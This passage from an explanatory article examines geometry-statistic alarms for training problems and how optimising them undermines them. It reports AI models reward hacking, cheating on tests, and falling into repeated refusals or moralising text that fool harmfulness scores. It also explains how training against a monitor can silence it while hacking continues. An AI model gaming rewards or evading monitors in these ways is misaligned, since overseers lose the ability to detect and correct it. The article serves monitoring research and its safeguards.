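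In this procedure, the targeted evaluations do more than the alarm to separate events from clean runs. Suppose an evaluation catches 90% of events and wrongly flags 2% of clean runs, and its errors are independent of the alarm's. Among the earlier 1,000 runs, evaluating only the 503 with alarms would find about 7 of the 10 events and wrongly flag 10 clean runs. Evaluating every run would find 9 events and wrongly flag 20 clean runs. Using the alarm would therefore halve the number of evaluations but miss about two more events, which is worthwhile only if the evaluations are very expensive.

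Investigations also take staff time. *No Second Run* reports that resolving five problems took about a month, even with AI agents searching more than 130 versions of the training code and 106 settings for the causes of unusual measurements. At that pace, investigating 173 false alarms would take almost three years.

### What training teams monitor

Wang writes that developers increasingly monitor RankMe during post-training, but open training reports from 2025 and 2026 don't describe geometry alarms in use. The monitoring they document relies mainly on simpler measurements:

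- *K2-V2* (2025) tracks jumps in the loss and the sizes of the gradients and parameters.
- *OPEN-1B* skips five steps if the gradient is too large, which happened twice in the whole run.
- *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes monitoring that helps find loss spikes, experts that have stopped working and activations that have become extremely large. The run had one isolated loss spike.
- *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) adds ability tests every 500 steps, including a check of the model's code on 200 Python problems. Developers inspect the results themselves, and a lasting decline could lead them to pause training.
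- *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists activation statistics among its measurements but doesn't mention effective rank. Collecting all the measurements at every step initially added about 15 seconds per step on 6,000 processors. Collecting them every 100 steps removed most of that cost but also most of the detail over time, so the team built its own collection system.

Companies that don't publish such reports may use geometry alarms privately.

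Large runs could test geometry alarms for loss spikes much better than the small experiments so far. The largest K2-Horizon model had 376 spike episodes, counting abandoned attempts, which was enough for its developers to test whether the size of the gradient gave any warning. It gave warning only in the last ten steps before a spike, when each standard deviation of increase nearly doubled the odds of one. The developers suspect that this rise was already part of the spike. The same analysis would work for effective rank if a team recorded it often enough. Reward hacking and backdoors don't recur hundreds of times in one run, so testing alarms for them would require many separate runs.

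## What happens when the statistic itself is optimised?

A statistic can work well as an alarm until the training process or the developer starts to favour certain readings. The readings then tend to improve whether or not the problem goes away. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Many behaviours, one number

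The problem arises because a summary statistic leaves out so much. The covariance matrix of a layer with 4,096 coordinates contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, and the effective rank reduces them to one. A cloud of points with variances of 8, 1 and 1 along three perpendicular directions has an effective rank of 1.9, whichever directions those are. A model could therefore change which directions it uses, and what it uses them for, without changing the statistic.

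The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that compressing a complex goal into one reward score gives different behaviours the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one might earn equal reward. Training then favours whichever is easier to produce. Adding an alarm statistic to the objective introduces a second score with the same weakness.

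### Pressure that nobody intended

A developer can influence a statistic without adding it to the loss. In experiments by Kulkarni and colleagues, weight decay changed the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, so tuning weight decay for performance also changes this statistic. Noise inflates effective rank, so a developer who prefers runs with a high rank may end up choosing noisy ones.

Discarding runs that set off the alarm can make reward hacking rarer, but any hacking that remains is hacking the alarm missed. Suppose that 10 of 100 runs contain reward hacking, and that the alarm fires in 8 of those and in 9 of the other 90. Discarding all 17 leaves 83 runs, of which 2 contain hacking, so the share falls from 10% to 2.4%. If the developer reuses the settings from the surviving runs, and those settings reproduce the same kind of hacking, the alarm will probably miss it again. Its sensitivity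 in the new runs would then be close to zero, although it was 80% in the original 100.

Restarting a run whenever the alarm fires has the same weakness. If the alarm misses hacking 20% of the time at random, a developer will get a run with no alarm after five attempts on average, even if the model hacks in every one.

### Putting the alarm in the objective

Miao and colleagues went further and trained against their own alarm. The alarm counts answers that lie improbably far from earlier ones in the reward model's compressed latent space. They turned the same Mahalanobis distance, D, into a penalty:

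training objective = reward − γ × D

The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty. One network now supplies the reward, the penalty and the alarm. A low outlier share could mean that the model hacks less, or that it has learned to hack in a way that keeps its answers close to its earlier ones.

Because D is relative to the spread of earlier answers, the penalty is small for movement in directions where those answers already varied widely. Training therefore favours changes that resemble ordinary variation, which are the changes the alarm is least sensitive to.

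Miao and colleagues also justify the penalty theoretically, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of the latent coordinates and that the weights are somewhat uncertain. The lowest plausible reward for an answer is then its estimated reward minus a constant times D. The penalty therefore guards against errors in the weights, which matter most for answers far from familiar ones. It does not help if the latent coordinates are a poor guide to what people want.

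### What the outside checks found

Miao and colleagues had no measure of the true reward. They looked at the latent space and also asked GPT-4 to compare answers during training and to label hacked ones.

Without the penalty, answers to harmlessness prompts still got somewhat worse late in training, while answers to helpfulness prompts did not. The penalty made training more stable and further reduced the share of answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked. GPT-4 also compared models trained on the compressed reward model with and without the penalty, and some of these comparisons were ties.

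| Language model | Helpfulness prompts: penalty won / lost | Harmlessness prompts: penalty won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.2% / 24.2% | 39.2% / 16.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% / 20.8% | 43.6% / 17.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.5% / 19.4% | 42.0% / 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.5% / 28.1% | 34.8% / 19.6% |

The gains were larger on harmlessness prompts, where more hacking had remained, as one would expect if the penalty removed hacking rather than just hiding it. The penalty also shortened Llama 2's answers, which is some evidence that the model had not switched to padding them.

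These checks have gaps. GPT-4's labels cover only familiar kinds of hacking, such as repetition and needless refusals, and its preferences may overlap with those of the reward model. For some competing reward models, Miao and colleagues assessed hacking only in their own latent space, because funds were limited. This favours their method, which trains a model to keep its answers close to earlier ones in that space.

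They also used the alarm to choose γ. The outlier share rose when γ was below 0.1 and stayed low from 0.1 upwards, so they recommend 0.1. This alone would be weak evidence, but GPT-4's comparisons favoured the same value. The penalty probably did reduce the familiar kinds of hacking, but the evidence for this comes from GPT-4's judgements rather than the low outlier share.

### When the monitored network can change

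In these experiments the reward model stays fixed, so training can lower the distance only by changing the text of the answers. If an alarm instead uses the representations of the model being trained, training can also change those representations without changing the model's behaviour.

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) shows that the result depends heavily on how the statistic is optimised. The researchers ran the same set of hacking answers through models before and after training. After training, the monitor still flagged nearly all of these answers if its score had been used to adjust the reward, but none if the score had been added directly to the loss. The latter result held across four monitor designs, with three random seeds each. Because the text of the answers was unchanged, the lack of flags could not mean that the hacking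 had gone. A likely reason for the difference is that a loss penalty adjusts the representations directly, while a reward only makes some answers more likely than others.

Using a separate, fixed model to score the answers also has limits. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), this approach kept the size of Llama's activations within 3% of the original. But with longer training, the answers became long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still received low harmfulness scores.

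A monitor can lose sensitivity even if the model never reward hacks. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a run without reward hacking in which the monitor at first wrongly flagged about 60% of answers. As training continued, the representations drifted in a way that reduced these false alarms, but the monitor's sensitivity to known hacks also fell from 89% to 48%. This change was not visible in the model's outputs.

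### Steering geometry to change grokking

The most direct test of optimising a geometry statistic comes from grokking. Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, trained small networks on clock addition, clock division and combining permutations, and used a penalty to push down the participation ratio of their representations:

loss = task loss + strength × (sum of all eigenvalues except the k largest)

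The penalty applies to every hidden layer and favours concentrating the variance in k directions. For MLPs, Kazanskii usually switched it on at step 2,000, after the network had had time to memorise its training questions. A run counted as grokking once its accuracy on new questions stayed almost equal to its perfect training accuracy for 100 steps.

| Network and task | Average step of grokking, no penalty | With the best penalty settings |
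|---|---|---|
| MLP, addition | 362,100 | 6,900 |
| MLP, division | 330,900 | 8,400 |
| MLP, permutations | 300,200 | 12,800 |
| Transformer, addition | 66,400 | 33,000 |
| Transformer, division | 89,400 | 48,700 |
| Transformer, permutations | 72,600 | 48,900 |

The averages for MLPs trained without the penalty count each run that never grokked as 500,000 steps. The results in the right-hand column are also somewhat optimistic, because Kazanskii chose the best settings after trying many. On permutations, a weaker penalty gave MLP averages between 149,300 and 273,600 steps across ten seeds, and some of those runs never grokked.

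In larger transformers, the penalty mostly prevented grokking. All five ordinary transformers at each width learned clock addition, but with the penalty only two of five did at a width of 64 and one of five at a width of 128. Kazanskii had kept k at 4, the best value for a width of 32, and suggests that larger models may need different settings.

### Cause and gauge

These results are good evidence that representations affect when grokking occurs, because changing the geometry should have made no difference if it only reflected the network's progress. They are weaker evidence that low dimension is the cause. In MLPs with 128 coordinates per layer, grokking occurred at about step 7,000 with k at either 16 or 64, and later, at steps 15,200 to 17,600, with k at 8 or less.

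Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0, with no geometric penalty, had much of the same effect, reducing the average time to grok clock addition to 27,200 steps. The geometric penalty also sums raw eigenvalues, so the network can lower it by reducing the total variance of its activations as well as by using fewer directions. A penalty on total variance with no target dimension would be a useful control. Mehendale and Chopra ran a control of this kind by capping the rank of the weights, which did not speed up grokking. Kazanskii acknowledges that the experiments don't establish dimension as the sole cause.

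As a gauge, the statistic became much harder to interpret. Kazanskii recorded when the participation ratio of the deepest hidden layer first fell below half its starting value, using MLPs on clock addition:

| | Dimension halves (step) | Grokking (step) | Gap (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 19,100 | 283,400 | 264,300 |
| With penalty, k from 8 to 64 | 3,700 to 3,900 | 5,900 to 6,900 | 2,200 to 3,000 |

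With the penalty on, the same fall in dimension came about 100 times closer to grokking, so an alarm calibrated on ordinary runs would have badly mistimed it. The first row leaves out the one ordinary run that never grokked, which could have shown whether the dimension falls without grokking. In the larger transformers, if the penalty lowered the dimension as intended, the gauge would have signalled grokking in runs that mostly never grokked.

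### Are structural measures inherently hard to game?

A person who knows how the detector works can also design around it, and this can make detection fail.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues recommend tracking structural properties that are "mathematically difficult for the policy to bypass" (the policy is the model being trained). Their examples include the cluster separation index from the first InfoRM paper. But in the same passage they warn that measures used to stop or regularise training are "highly susceptible to Goodhart's law", and they offer no proof that structural measures are an exception.

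The claim is partly true. In InfoRM, the reward depends only on the latent representation, so an answer's reward can't change unless its representation does. Under Miao and colleagues' weighted-sum assumption, an answer whose reward is three standard deviations above the old average must have a Mahalanobis distance of at least 3 from the old centre.

This guarantee is very weak in a space with many dimensions. With 128 coordinates, the squared distance of ordinary answers already averages 128, and the smallest shift that raises the average reward above that of 99.9% of earlier answers would add only 9. If every answer shifted this way, the outlier share would rise only from 1% to about 4%. These figures assume that representations are normally distributed with a known mean and covariance. Genuinely better answers would need the same minimum shift to gain as much reward, so even a clear rise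 in the outlier share would not prove that the model was hacking.

By contrast, a developer, or a training process with the right incentive, can change the participation ratio, a dimension count, easily and with little computation. Kazanskii found that the ratio fell sharply as soon as the penalty began. Computing the penalty on a random 5% of the training questions at each step (141 examples) sped up grokking almost as much as using all of them.

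### Which safeguards help?

The clearest precaution is to keep the statistic out of the loss. Developers will find it harder to keep it out of model selection, because stopping a run after an alarm is a form of selection. A reasonable compromise is to investigate when the alarm goes off, but use separate tests to decide whether to keep the run.

Keeping the probe set secret makes it harder for a person to plan around the alarm, but it offers little protection once the statistic is part of the training objective. Miao and colleagues trained with the penalty on prompts from two datasets, and the outlier share stayed low on all 15 datasets they tested. A secret set of similar prompts would probably have given the same reassuring result.

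Using several measures helps only if they depend on different information. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 have the same participation ratio as variances of 7.8, 2.2 and 0, about 1.5, but their effective ranks are 1.9 and 1.7, so tracking both statistics would reveal a shift from the first set to the second. Neither statistic would change if the same variances moved to different directions, so the shortcut score of Wu and Tang would add more than a third formula based on the spectrum. Simple measurements can also help. In one experiment in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, training against an internal monitor made activations larger, so tracking their size would have shown that the monitor's low reading needed checking.

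Developers can also test the alarm by regularly running known examples of hacking through the model. Researchers discovered the fall in sensitivity from 89% to 48% this way. The test does not work for a fixed reward model like InfoRM's, which always represents the same answer in essentially the same way.

If the test shows that a detector has stopped working, refitting it may help. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a fixed detector stopped flagging harmful answers after training, although a newly fitted one could still have told them apart from harmless ones. Refitting requires labelled examples and isn't possible for effective rank, which has no fitted parameters.

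Independent tests of behaviour are the strongest safeguard. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) reports the same near-zero reading in runs where models cheated on 9% to 16% of answers and in runs where they cheated on 88% to 94%. Only held-out tests distinguished them. However, such tests detect only problems that someone thought to look for, and the main reason for wanting a geometry alarm was to avoid that limit. The tests can also become optimisation targets if developers repeatedly use them to choose between runs, so it is worth reserving some for the final model.
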